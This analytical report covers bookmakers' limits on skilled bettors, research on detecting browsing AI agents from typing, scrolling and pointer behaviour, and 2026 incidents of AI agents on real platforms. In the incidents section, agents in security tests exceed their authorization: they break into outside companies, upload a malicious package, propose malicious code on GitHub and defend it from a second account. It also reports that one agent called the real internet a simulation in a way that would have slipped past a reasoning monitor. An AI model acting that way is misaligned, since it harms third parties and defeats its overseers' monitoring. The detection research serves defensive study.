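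Incentives also affect what operators publish. A chess site can deter cheaters by announcing how many accounts it has closed, but estimating publicly how many of those closures were wrongful would invite appeals. Bookmakers have even less to gain from publishing their error rates, and details of their methods could help skilled bettors avoid detection.

In April 2025 the Massachusetts Gaming Commission asked sportsbooks for information they don't normally disclose, including which metrics they used, whether AI helped set stake factors, and how a limited customer could return to the normal maximum. It also asked each company how many customers it had ever cut to a stake factor of zero, and why in each case. To get voluntary answers, it promised to keep them confidential.

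### Is it fair to limit winners?

The bookmaker's 1% threshold leaves out the cost to the customer. If losing access costs an ordinary bettor £200, counting that loss raises L_F from £20 to £220 and the threshold to about 10%. Customers also object that bookmakers restrict them when they bet well but welcome them when they bet badly. In Massachusetts, very few of the limited customers were VIPs.

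Operators reply that they have to manage their risks, and they have a reasonable economic argument. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, a dealer that can't identify informed customers must offer everyone worse prices. Similarly, a bookmaker that couldn't limit individuals might offer all its customers worse odds or smaller maximum bets. This argument supports limits on customers who actually cost the bookmaker money, but it is a poor defense of limits on ordinary customers or of refusing to explain them.

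British regulation allows bookmakers to restrict successful bettors. Rhodes wrote that bookmakers may make commercial decisions as long as they don't discriminate on the basis of legally protected characteristics, which don't include being a successful bettor. The government's review of gambling law proposed no changes to the practice, according to SBC News (2025).

Rhodes nevertheless worried that restrictions could push customers to illegal operators or lead them to use several accounts, which would undermine controls against crime and make it harder to protect customers and spot corrupt betting. Using several accounts would also make skilled bettors harder to detect, because each account would have a shorter history. Rhodes did not estimate how often customers respond in either way.

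Rhodes also said bookmakers should tell customers how, when and why they might restrict an account, and make sure customers know about any restrictions before they deposit money or bet. *As the Commission focuses on account restrictions, caution is needed*, a commentary by the law firm Wiggin, argues that imposing a restriction without giving reasons isn't unfair if the bookmaker has warned customers that it might. Nobody has a right to bet, and British consumer law generally treats an omission as unfair only if it misleads people into decisions they wouldn't otherwise make. That argument depends on how clear the warning is. Someone told only that "limits may apply" might have chosen another bookmaker had they known that consistently getting good odds would reduce their maximum bet to a few pounds.

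### The Massachusetts notice rule

Massachusetts is the first US state to require sportsbooks to explain why they limit a bettor. Its rule, in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *205 CMR 238.30 Redline*, calls for "timely notice" of a limit, a specific reason and a list of the markets affected. The commissioners approved it unanimously in February 2026, and it took effect on June 1. The rule doesn't restrict whom sportsbooks may limit or by how much.

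The commission settled the practical terms at the same meeting, as Edelstein (2026), in *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You’ll Now Know Why*, reported:

- Sportsbooks must send the notice within 48 hours of imposing a limit.
- Each further reduction requires a new notice with a new explanation.
- The rule covers existing limits, including those carried over from another state.
- Sportsbooks must keep the notices, and the commission plans to audit them.

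One operator suggested telling customers that a limit was "due to a business decision". Commissioner Paul Brodeur called this "kind of offensive", and the commission ruled out such generic explanations.

The first notices were more specific, but still hard to dispute. Legal Sports Report points out that they usually named a type of behavior without saying what the customer did. A customer accused of betting like "a network of restricted users" can't show that the resemblance is accidental without knowing which bets or users the sportsbook means.

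A customer can file a complaint, and the commission's general rules require the sportsbook to reply in writing within ten business days, with specific reasons if it refuses the request. The customer can then go to the commission, which can order the sportsbook to correct a problem. But the notice rule leaves sportsbooks free to limit anyone, so a customer who proves the stated reason wrong may not get the limit removed.

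Sportsbooks could safely explain some signals in more detail than others. A bettor who learns that uneven stakes look suspicious can round them and lose almost nothing, but lowering a high closing line value (CLV) means taking worse odds, which gives up some of the edge. Sportsbooks could therefore tell customers their average CLV without giving skilled bettors much help in hiding, and ordinary customers would have a figure they could check.

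Enforcement has barely begun. *Massachusetts Reviews Fanatics, BetMGM Compliance Lapses* (Mullan, 2026) reports that a commission staff memo alleges Fanatics failed to notify 132 customers it had limited between July 29 and September 7, 2026. The papers for the commission's November 5 meeting announced no penalty.

### Evidence that disappears

Once a bookmaker closes an account, it can't find out whether the customer was skilled. Suppose it acts after 12 independent bets with an average CLV of 6%. If CLV varies by 5 percentage points from bet to bet, the customer's true average could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. With the bookmaker's margin in Whelan's basketball data, a bettor needs about 4.7% to break even, so this customer may or may not have been a threat. After 100 bets with the same average, the range would have narrowed to about 5–7%, which is entirely above break-even.

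Lowering a customer's stake factor preserves more evidence than closing the account, but a bettor who can stake only £5 may leave, move serious bets to a friend's account, or bet less carefully. Bets placed after the restriction therefore don't reliably show how the customer would have bet without it.

The missing evidence also affects future decisions. If a bookmaker treats every restricted account as a confirmed skilled bettor and trains its detection software on those accounts, the software will repeat the bookmaker's mistakes. Fewer complaints or losses wouldn't show that the software was accurate, since restricting customers at random would also reduce losses to skilled bettors.

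A bookmaker could measure its errors by leaving a random sample of flagged accounts open. Suppose it would normally close every flagged account, but keeps 200 of them open at a tenth of the normal maximum stake. If 5% of flagged customers are skilled, the sample should include about 10 skilled bettors, who cost £200 each, and 190 ordinary customers, who bring in £15 each. The bookmaker would make £850 and learn that limiting the flagged accounts was more profitable than closing them. With enough bets from each account to identify the skilled bettors, it could also estimate their share of flagged customers to within about three percentage points.

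Currency brokers don't need such an experiment. The market price keeps moving after a broker passes a trade on, so the broker can still calculate the markout and see whether holding the trade would have been better.

Limited customers in Massachusetts continued to generate closing line value (CLV) data, which sportsbooks could use to correct mistaken limits, but the sportsbooks left most stake factors unchanged. The commission's staff proposed studying a cap on the share of customers a sportsbook could limit. A cap would give sportsbooks a reason to find their errors, because each limit on an ordinary customer would leave one fewer for skilled bettors.

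## Telling AI agents from people by how they use a website

Typing, scrolling and pointer movement can help show whether a person or a program is using a website. Several research groups tested this in 2026 on browsing agents, AI agents that operate an ordinary web browser for a user.

### How a browsing agent works and what traces it leaves

A browsing agent works in a loop. It reads the current page and passes the contents to a language model, which chooses an action such as clicking a button. Other software carries out that action in the browser, and the agent then reads the changed page.

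Some agents read a page's underlying code, some read screenshots of the page, and some use both (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, *FP-Agent*, 2026). Many act by sending commands through Playwright, a tool for automating browsers, or through a control channel built into Chrome.

A person has to move the pointer across the screen to reach a button, but software can place it there directly. Wang and colleagues compared seven agents with student volunteers and found differences in typing, scrolling and pointer movement:

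| | Students | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | Long, uneven gaps between keys, often with the next key down before the last one is up | Some paste or fill in whole fields at once, and others press keys a few thousandths of a second apart |
| Scrolling | Smooth and variable | Sudden jumps |
| Pointer | A continuous path to each button | No path, only an appearance at the button just before the click |

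Browser Use, an open-source agent, held each key down for about 10 milliseconds and pressed the next one about 5 milliseconds after releasing it. That is about 65 characters a second, compared with about five for a person typing 60 words a minute.

Scrolling can also suggest how an agent reads a page. An agent that has the page's code can jump straight to a button, whereas one that relies on screenshots tends to scroll in steps and take a new screenshot after each. But OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent scrolled farther and for longer than the students did on average, so a rule based only on scrolling distance would have misclassified it.

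An agent may also pause while its model generates the next steps, then act in a quick burst. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded the longest gaps between actions for AutoGen, probably because AutoGen calls its model before every action. Pauses are weaker evidence than a jumping pointer, because people also stop to think.

Most of these signs can have innocent causes. A password manager fills in a field without keystrokes, many people paste text, and someone using a phone has no mouse pointer. A detector therefore has to combine several signs and allow for the visitor's device.

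### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and replying to a forum discussion. They ran each of the seven agents 1,000 times. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, which produced 546 sessions.

The researchers then trained a program, also named FP-Agent, on 80% of the sessions to label each visitor as a human or as one of the seven agents, and tested it on the rest. They scored it by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of a group that the test finds:

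F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

FP-Agent scored 0.9994 out of a perfect 1 using only typing, scrolling and pointer data. It scored 0.82 using only browser characteristics, such as screen size and installed fonts, mainly because three of the agents could look identical when they ran on the same computer. It made no errors when it used both kinds of data. It needed about a minute of activity to approach its best performance with both, and about three minutes with behavior alone.

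Wang and colleagues also turned on the free tools for blocking AI bots from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. Those tools fully blocked only one agent, Manus, while FP-Agent detected all seven. The comparison favors FP-Agent because it was trained on the same seven agents on the same website. Cloudflare's free tools are aimed largely at programs that collect web pages, and the researchers think the tools caught Manus because it identifies itself. The test also didn't include Precursor, a Cloudflare system that the company's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes as continuously monitoring visitors' browsers for subtly inhuman behavior.

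FP-Agent's near-perfect scores leave a lot of uncertainty about how often it would flag real people. A fifth of 546 is about 109 human sessions. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of making no errors in 109 independent sessions is

(1 − f)^109

which doesn't fall below 5% until f reaches 2.7%. A flawless result is therefore compatible with a false positive rate of nearly 3%.

On a site where agents account for 1% of sessions, only 27% of the sessions flagged by a detector with that false positive rate would come from agents, even if it caught every agent. A rate of 0.1% would raise that share to about 91%, but the researchers would need to test about 3,000 human sessions with no false positives to show that the rate was that low.

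Even 109 sessions overstate the evidence, because each student contributed about ten. Unless the researchers put all of each student's sessions in either the training set or the test set, FP-Agent had already trained on other sessions by most of the students in the test. If they had tested it only on 11 students it had never seen, a fifth of the total, and it had flagged none of them, it could still wrongly flag up to 24% of new people. Undergraduates also probably use computers in more similar ways than a bookmaker's customers do.

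FP-Agent did worse on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 using behavior alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. It may have made some of those errors by mistaking one agent for another, so we can't tell from the drop how many people it would have flagged.

Adding browser characteristics raised the scores on unfamiliar tasks to between 0.93 and 0.97. But five of the agents ran on a few computers belonging to the researchers, while the students used their own, so FP-Agent may have partly learned to recognize those computers. Recognizing a computer would be little help when a customer bets by hand in the morning and lets an agent use the same browser in the afternoon.

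### People, bots and a third category

Many detectors ask only whether a visitor is a human or a bot, in the older sense of a program that follows a fixed script. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), a team based mainly in Munich, examined what such detectors do with AI agents in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* They trained four detectors on humans and bots, then gave them 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's model Claude had operated Chrome through Playwright. Three of the four took many of the agents for people:

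| Type of detector | Share of agents labeled human |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% |
| SAINT, a more complex neural network | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
| XGBoost, another method using decision trees | 0% |

The team then added "agent" as a third label and trained SAINT and two tree-based methods on examples of all three groups. They did this with ten random divisions of the data. In all 30 tests, the detectors found every agent and didn't label any human or bot as an agent.

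Choudhary and colleagues attribute the earlier errors to the lack of a third label for agents, but their experiment doesn't isolate that cause. XGBoost caught every agent with only two labels, although the team considers this a fragile coincidence. More importantly, adding the third label also meant adding agents to the training data. A fairer comparison would have trained the two-label detectors on the same agent sessions, marked as bots. The researchers accept that such a detector would recognize agents, but point out that it couldn't tell them apart from other bots. The experiment does show that a detector should be trained on examples of agents before a website relies on it to find them. The third label is still useful to a site that wants to admit a customer's shopping agent and block a script that tries stolen passwords.

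The human and agent sessions also involved different tasks. The human sessions came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. These people used a mouse but had nothing to type or scroll. Claude's tasks included filling in forms, logging in to accounts and reading Wikipedia. A detector could therefore have done well just by learning to recognize when someone was solving a CAPTCHA.

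The researchers knew about this problem and removed the measurements most obviously tied to the task, such as typing speed and scrolling. Detection remained perfect, so the detectors weren't just classifying visitors who type as agents. But mouse activity also depends on the task, since people move the mouse more when solving a visual puzzle than when reading an article. The number of mouse movements per second was one of the two measurements that were enough to find every agent. The FP-Agent experiment is stronger on this point because its students and agents did the same tasks, and it also found that the agents' pointers jumped. The difference in tasks is therefore unlikely to explain the whole Munich result, though its perfect scores may be too optimistic.

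Choudhary and colleagues still detected every agent after dropping all measurements of Claude's pauses. They had expected the pauses to distinguish Claude from people, since the model has to think between bursts of action. They concluded that the signal comes from the automation software rather than the model's reasoning, since the software doesn't produce the stream of small movements that a physical mouse does.

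This makes the "agent" label less informative than it sounds. The researchers generated numbers to imitate bots instead of recording real ones. An ordinary script run through Playwright might leave much the same trace as Claude, and the study can't show whether the detectors would tell the two apart. A trace of the automation software also wouldn't show whether the model behind it makes good decisions.

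Detection remained perfect when Wang and colleagues altered the agents' behavior in several ways, but they expect detection to become harder as agents become more humanlike.

The three-label detectors never mistook a person for an agent, but they labeled between 0.7% and 1.5% of people as bots. A website that blocks both agents and bots would turn those people away. The rate on a real site could be higher or lower, depending on how closely real bots resemble the simulated ones.

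### Which product, and which model?

Once a website's operator has concluded that a visitor is an agent, they may want to know which product it is. Kang and colleagues tried to identify agents by product. They ran six agents and three conventional crawlers (programs that follow links and collect pages) 30 times each on a seven-page site, and recruited 30 people to visit the same pages.

Some of the pages were unusual. On one, a button appeared only when the pointer was over a panel, and on another, the labels in the page's code didn't match the answers on the screen. The researchers recorded each visitor's behavior, the timing of requests to the site, and technical details of the connection.

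Behavior alone identified the people and all six products with 100% accuracy. Request timing was 86% accurate, and the two kinds of connection data were 77% and 82% accurate. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had nearly identical connection data but differed in how they moved the mouse and typed.

Part of this success may depend on the test site. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the hidden button, and the other four agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs. The classifier could use data on which pages a visitor had opened. A betting site has no such pages, so a classifier there would lack those clues. With only 30 people in the human sample, finding no errors is still consistent with a false positive rate of up to 9.5%. All 30 used the researchers' laptop to protect their privacy, so the human connection data comes from a single computer.

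Three of the six products (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) ran on the same language model, so the differences between them must have come largely from the harness, the software that shows the model a page and carries out the actions it outputs.

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) instead kept the harness the same and changed the model. They had 14 models answer questions using Wikipedia and choose products on Amazon, with 1,050 tasks in four sets. They then used a classifier to predict which model was acting from 41 measurements, including pause length, click position and scroll depth.

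The paper's highest reported score, 96%, is the F1 for one easily recognized model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of tasks. Macro F1, which averages the scores of all 14 models, was between 73% and 79%. Guessing would have scored about 7%, so the models did behave differently. The length and regularity of their pauses were especially useful for telling them apart. Models that answered more questions correctly were not clearly easier or harder to recognize.

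The classifier did much worse when conditions changed:

| What changed between training and testing | Macro F1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73–79% | 7% |
| The set of tasks, on the same website | 41–56% | 7% |
| The website | 26–30% | 7% |
| The harness, with six models | 10–21% | 17% |

The classifier did no better than guessing when the models ran in a new harness. Training it on examples from both harnesses brought macro F1 back to between 74% and 81%, so a website could recognize models in several harnesses if it had examples of each. Retraining took about three seconds, but collecting the original examples took about three days and $2,890 in fees for the models the team accessed online. A website would have to keep collecting examples as companies released new models and harnesses.

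The classifier also needed a fairly long visit. Its macro F1 averaged 27% after ten recorded events, such as clicks and keystrokes, and 72% after 100. A customer who logs in and places one bet may not generate that many. The classifier was often only somewhat better than chance at detecting that a visitor was a model missing from its training data.

All the sessions in this experiment came from agents. Lugoloobi and colleagues assume that the website has already ruled out a human visitor, so their results don't show how often people would be mistaken for agents. They worry mainly about the agents' users, since a hostile website could choose an attack known to work on a particular model.

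### From one session to an account

Bookmakers and exchanges usually have many sessions from each customer, which should help if a detector's errors are independent. A detector that wrongly flagged 2.7% of a person's sessions would then flag three in a row only about once in 50,000 times. But errors may repeat because a person's habits persist. Someone who navigates by keyboard and lets a password manager fill in forms may look automated on every visit, and more sessions would only make the false evidence look stronger. An out-of-date chess rating causes the same problem in tests for cheating, because the same error affects every game.

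Real accounts can also mix human and automated activity. A customer might log in, read the news, and ask an agent to place the bets. The experiments labeled each whole session as human or automated, so they don't show how well a detector would find two minutes of automation within an hour of ordinary use. A website would have to judge short stretches separately, with less evidence about each.

Some AI systems, like traders who use an exchange's official programming interface, leave no record of typing or pointer movement on the website. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), AI assistants can request a page's contents without loading the page in a browser, so the code that records this behavior never runs. Detectors that rely on these records are useful only where customers have to use the website itself.

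### A vendor's test of commercial tools

Commercial detectors may differ greatly from the ones in these experiments, but public evidence about them is poor. In late October 2026, Resemble AI, which sells detection software, released a model that it says detected at least 98.8% of agents built to hide their automation. Six widely used competing tools detected between 3.1% and 14.8%, according to *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026).

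Resemble AI ran the test itself. It named the competing tools but didn't publish the number of sessions, a list of the agents, or the share of real people that its model wrongly flagged. The last figure matters because a tool that flagged every visitor would have caught 100% of the agents. The result would also be much less impressive if the company trained its model on the same kinds of agents it used in the test, as Wang and colleagues did in their comparison with Cloudflare.

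The low scores of the other tools are plausible, since the Munich study also found that detectors built for ordinary bots could miss agents. But those detectors missed at most 39%, while Resemble AI says its competitors missed at least 85%. The gap could exist because the tests used different agents, or because Resemble AI's test happened to suit its own product. People outside the company can't tell why the results differ without access to the sessions from its test.

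Resemble AI's new product sorts visitors into people, AI agents and bots, according to *Resemble AI launches tool to spot agents on websites* (Sugue, 2026). In *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human* (Zorz, 2026), the company's chief executive, Zohaib Ahmed, says security teams are also looking for groups of sessions that behave alike or pursue the same goal. Bookmakers look for linked accounts in much the same way, and both methods risk flagging people who merely behave alike.

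### Agents that identify themselves

An AI agent could identify itself so that websites don't have to guess from its behavior. Browsers and bots already send websites a line of text, called the user agent, that names the software making the request. But anyone can change that text. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes bots that claimed to be AI agents and a real agent that claimed to be a desktop browser.

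Web Bot Auth, a newer system, makes such claims hard to fake. The company behind an agent holds a secret digital key and publishes a matching public one. The agent uses the secret key to sign part of each request, and the website checks the signature with the public key. A program without the secret key can copy the agent's name but can't produce a valid signature.

A valid signature is therefore much better evidence than any pattern of typing or scrolling, and a website can check it on the first request. Ordinary customers also shouldn't be mistaken for agents, because a person's browser has no reason to send a signature. But the signature shows only who is responsible for the agent, not whether the agent behaves well. Cloudflare says it also tracks the behavior of the bots and agents in its directory, and will withdraw verified status from those that abuse it.

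The system covers only agents whose makers choose to use it. Wang and colleagues list four of their seven agents (OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern) as not participating. Participating agents can also choose which requests to sign. An unsigned request could therefore come from a person, a script or an undeclared agent. Websites can't block all unsigned requests, because nearly all their human customers send them.

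Operators of legitimate agents have a reason to sign their agents' requests if websites give signed agents better access. Akamai, another company that filters web traffic, warns that useful agents without proper authentication may be grouped with harmful bots. A customer whose agent beats a bookmaker's odds has a reason to leave its requests unsigned, because the bookmaker could limit the account if it identified the agent.

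## AI agents on real platforms: how common they are and who noticed them

Very few AI agents identify themselves to the websites they use, according to Arkose Labs, which sells tools for detecting automated visitors. In its analysis of activity on customers' websites from July to September 2026, 97.7% of the sessions it attributed to legitimate AI agents had no verified identity (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). About 65% of its customers had seen agents logging in, registering or checking out.

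The 97.7% figure covers only agents that Arkose must have recognized some other way, or it couldn't have counted them. It leaves out any agents Arkose mistook for people, so it isn't the share of agents that escape detection. The 65% is a share of companies, so a bank with one agent session counts as much as a bank with a million. A bookmaker or exchange would need to know the share of its accounts that agents operate, and neither figure gives that base rate.

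Any estimate would also go out of date quickly. Sessions from Muse, Meta's personal agent, rose more than 30-fold in September. Muse looks like an ordinary Chrome browser to the websites it visits. Another agent, Instinct, uses techniques common among attackers, which made 96.8% of its sessions look medium or high risk. Arkose linked none of those sessions to an attack, but a website that blocked sessions that looked risky would have turned away nearly all of Instinct's users.

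Companies that sell detection tools benefit when the problem looks large. Their customers are also an unrepresentative sample, since businesses that already get a lot of automated traffic are more likely to buy such tools.

### Impostors and a fleet of browsers

Individual cases are more informative than these totals because they can show what gave an account away. The clue may come from the outcome record, the decision record or the interaction trace. It may also come from the infrastructure behind the account (its computers, networks and software) or from a confession by someone involved.

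Cequence, another seller of detection tools, published two such cases in November 2026. The first was the group of bots, mentioned earlier, that posed as a well-known AI agent. Pogorelec reports that they made 414,210 visits to an online marketplace in one week. Every visit went to the sign-in page and failed, because attackers were trying stolen passwords. The clue was the decision record, which contradicted the name the bots gave. The impostors made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents Cequence counted across five industries that week, so counting them as agents would have made agent traffic look about two and a half times as large as it was.

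The second case was the agent that posed as a desktop browser. Its traffic appeared on a telephone company's website the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent. Within three weeks, it grew from about 100 requests a day to at least 19,000. The agent signed in, read bills and put devices in shopping carts. When a new version of the browser came out, almost all of this traffic switched to it within 48 hours, while the company's human customers took about two weeks. Cequence concluded that a single operator was updating a fleet of browsers.

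This infrastructure clue is strong evidence about the whole group but weak evidence about any one visitor. If customers updated at a steady rate over two weeks, about one in seven would have the new version after two days. Seeing that version would then multiply the odds that a visitor was an agent by about seven, so if 1% of visitors were agents, the chance would rise to only about 7%. Cequence must also have used some other feature to group the requests before it could measure how fast the group updated.

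The telephone company let the agent continue. Most agents that vendors find seem to run similar errands. In a separate Cequence sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products. Nothing suggests that these automated agents are superior actors.

### The Reddit experiment

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to change their mind, and award a "delta" to any commenter who succeeds. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used multiple accounts to post AI-written comments there without telling anyone. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments.

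The researchers said in a draft of their findings, quoted by iAfrica, that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. They also wrote that the forum's users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. The moderators found out when the researchers told them, according to Ho (2025), and then informed the forum's 3.8 million members. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reproduces part of the moderators' announcement.

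Silence from users doesn't prove that nobody was suspicious, since a reader who suspects a bot may move on without commenting. It also doesn't show whether Reddit's automated systems detected anything, because they can act against accounts without a public announcement.

The accounts' record of deltas contained plenty of evidence that they were unusual. If ordinary comments earn deltas 2.6% of the time, a third as often as the AI comments did, an account with the AI's success rate would stand out after roughly 100 comments, at the usual 5% false positive rate and 80% chance of detection. But the test would be just as likely to flag an equally persuasive human. The researchers compared the AI with human commenters in general, so their result doesn't show how it compared with the forum's best debaters.

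These accounts also weren't fully AI agents, because a researcher read every comment before it appeared. If the researchers pasted the comments in by hand, even a perfect analysis of the interaction trace would have identified a human user.

### Fake contributors on GitHub

In July 2026, AI agents created accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, and used them to deceive people. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the agents on a hacking challenge and had deliberately given them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of the 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 model proposed malicious code for a real open-source project.

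Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the project's maintainer about the code. The agent used a second account to defend the first, and Demir began to doubt the warning, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). Demir then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, but didn't realize that an AI was arguing back. GitHub had separately suspended one of the agent's accounts over malicious code.

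Demir detected the attack from the decision record but couldn't identify the attacker from it. AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test computer through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team could then read the agent's activity and see what had happened. GitHub couldn't have reached the same conclusion from Tor traffic alone, because people use Tor too.

Agents in separate test runs also shared GitHub accounts, and one left public messages offering to cooperate with others. An account may therefore show the activity of several agents or only part of one agent's activity, just as a Polymarket wallet may not correspond to one person.

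The GitHub account Kai Gritun looked more capable. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes how the agent behind it copied popular projects and submitted technically correct fixes, quickly building a reputation that would take a human developer months. That pace is a clue from the decision record. An infrastructure clue came from an email header, which identified the sending computer as a Mac mini. That would fit an agent running on consumer hardware, but many programmers own a Mac mini, and a person could have submitted fixes that software wrote.

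### Who noticed the intrusions of 2026

Several developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In tests run by the company Irregular, models had to find hidden information in a fictional company's network. Irregular had mistakenly left the internet accessible, and some models attacked real companies instead. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three intrusions. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) covers one by a Meta model, and Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) describes three by Google's Gemini. In a separate case, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

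| Whose model | Who noticed first | Had the company it entered noticed? | Clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | Anthropic | No, in the two cases where Anthropic could reach the company | Decision record (full transcripts) |
| Meta's | Unclear, but Irregular told Meta | Not public | Not public |
| Google's | Unclear, but Irregular told the developers | Not public | Not public |
| OpenAI's | Hugging Face | Yes | Decision record and infrastructure (security logs) |

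Irregular told Meta about the intrusion by Meta's model, according to OODA Loop. Google contacted the companies whose systems Gemini had entered, but they may already have spotted an intruder without knowing it was Gemini.

The two companies that Anthropic reached had missed simple attacks, such as exploiting weak passwords. Two cases are too few to show how often companies miss such attacks. If companies caught three quarters of them, they would still miss two in a row about 6% of the time.

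In one of Anthropic's three incidents, Mythos 5 opened an account on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 computers had run it. As on GitHub, a platform could recognize harmful activity in the decision record without knowing that an AI was responsible.

Hugging Face detected an intrusion with a monitoring system that uses AI to look for related warning signs in security logs. Its staff then used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The intruder had carried out thousands of actions from many short-lived computing environments. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous agent, but the company didn't know which model the agent used or who was running it.

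OpenAI took several days to connect the attack to its own models. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on July 16, the day of the disclosure, whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help canceling Hugging Face passwords and keys it had found while investigating its models. Hugging Face had already canceled them, and OpenAI realized that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced the connection the next day, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

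Hugging Face's success is only modest evidence that a bookmaker could find an AI agent among its customers. Security staff look for unauthorized access, whether a person or an AI is responsible. An agent that logs in with its owner's password and places well-chosen bets wouldn't trigger the same alerts.

### What the AI's developer can see

A developer that runs a model for its customers can often read the prompts they give it, whereas an outside platform sees only what the account does. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned accounts that a hacking group had used to automate much of a spying campaign. The clue was in a decision record that included the hackers' requests to the model, so such bans don't show that the targets, who couldn't see those requests, could have recognized the AI.

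When Google investigated a group of hackers in 2026, it had to work from the outside, using the traces they left. It found evidence that they had used a language model to discover a software flaw, according to Fortune (2026). Google didn't name the model, but said it was probably neither Gemini nor Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The evidence concerned how the hackers found the flaw, so people may have carried out other parts of the attack.

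Prompts and a model's reasoning can also mislead safety systems. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the developers' safety filters blocked their requests because they contained the attacker's commands. Anthropic (2026) tested monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning and found that the software would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation.

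Developers cannot see what customers do with a model they run on their own computers. Hugging Face finished its investigation by running the freely available model GLM-5.2 itself, and none of the data left its systems. A bettor could do the same, and the developer would have no prompts to read.

### AI-run accounts on prediction markets

There is much less evidence from prediction markets. ACDC describes AI bots on Polymarket that forecast outcomes or alert traders to possible insider trading, but there seems to be no reliable public count of them.

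Polymarket's ledger records every trade, but it doesn't show who or what chose it. The 760 wallets that ACDC labeled "Bots" are partly automated, but they aren't necessarily run by language models, since simple arbitrage programs can trade all day without one. An AI that only sends alerts may not have a wallet.

For now, the clearest sign that an AI agent runs a particular wallet would be the owner saying so. Even that could be unreliable, because someone selling a trading bot has a reason to exaggerate how much the AI does.

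### The cases nobody reports

Every case here became public because somebody noticed it or admitted it. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that Irregular declined in August 2026 to say whether its error had affected other clients. Google's model had already entered three companies in May, but Google didn't confirm this publicly until September, so a count made in August would have missed all three intrusions.

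Anthropic initially missed a case even though it had the transcripts. It first searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It found a fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering records for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

The discoveries also depended on each other. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection before then. Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27, and Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July. The Meta and Google cases may therefore have become known only because Hugging Face had caught another company's model. If Hugging Face had missed it, the public record of 2026 could include far fewer incidents, even though the models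 would have behaved the same way.

Estimating the total number of cases from the known ones requires knowing what share become public. Ten known cases would mean about 11 in total if 90% become public, or 1,000 if 1% do. The share is probably lowest for accounts that make money without breaking any rules. The Zurich researchers had to disclose what they had done eventually because they intended to publish their results, but someone whose AI agent is beating a bookmaker has good reason to keep it secret.

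## Would decision records reveal a capable AI agent?

The owner of a profitable AI agent can avoid leaving typing and pointer clues by trading through an official programming interface, but the platform still receives every bet or trade. For an operator to find the agent from those decisions, six things have to be true:

1. The agent gains a measurable advantage on the platform.
2. The platform has a benchmark that arrives soon and is better than the agent.
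3. The operator can tie enough decisions to one actor.
4. The pattern of decisions separates AI from skilled people, teams and people who use AI advice.
5. The agent does not give up enough of its advantage to look ordinary.
6. The operator has a reason to look.

If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all six would hold only 26% of the time.

### How good AI agents are now

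The best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten leading bots with ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero would mean that the teams did equally well:

| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
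| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

If the teams had been equally good in summer 2026, luck would have produced a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, so the average bot is probably much weaker than the best ones.

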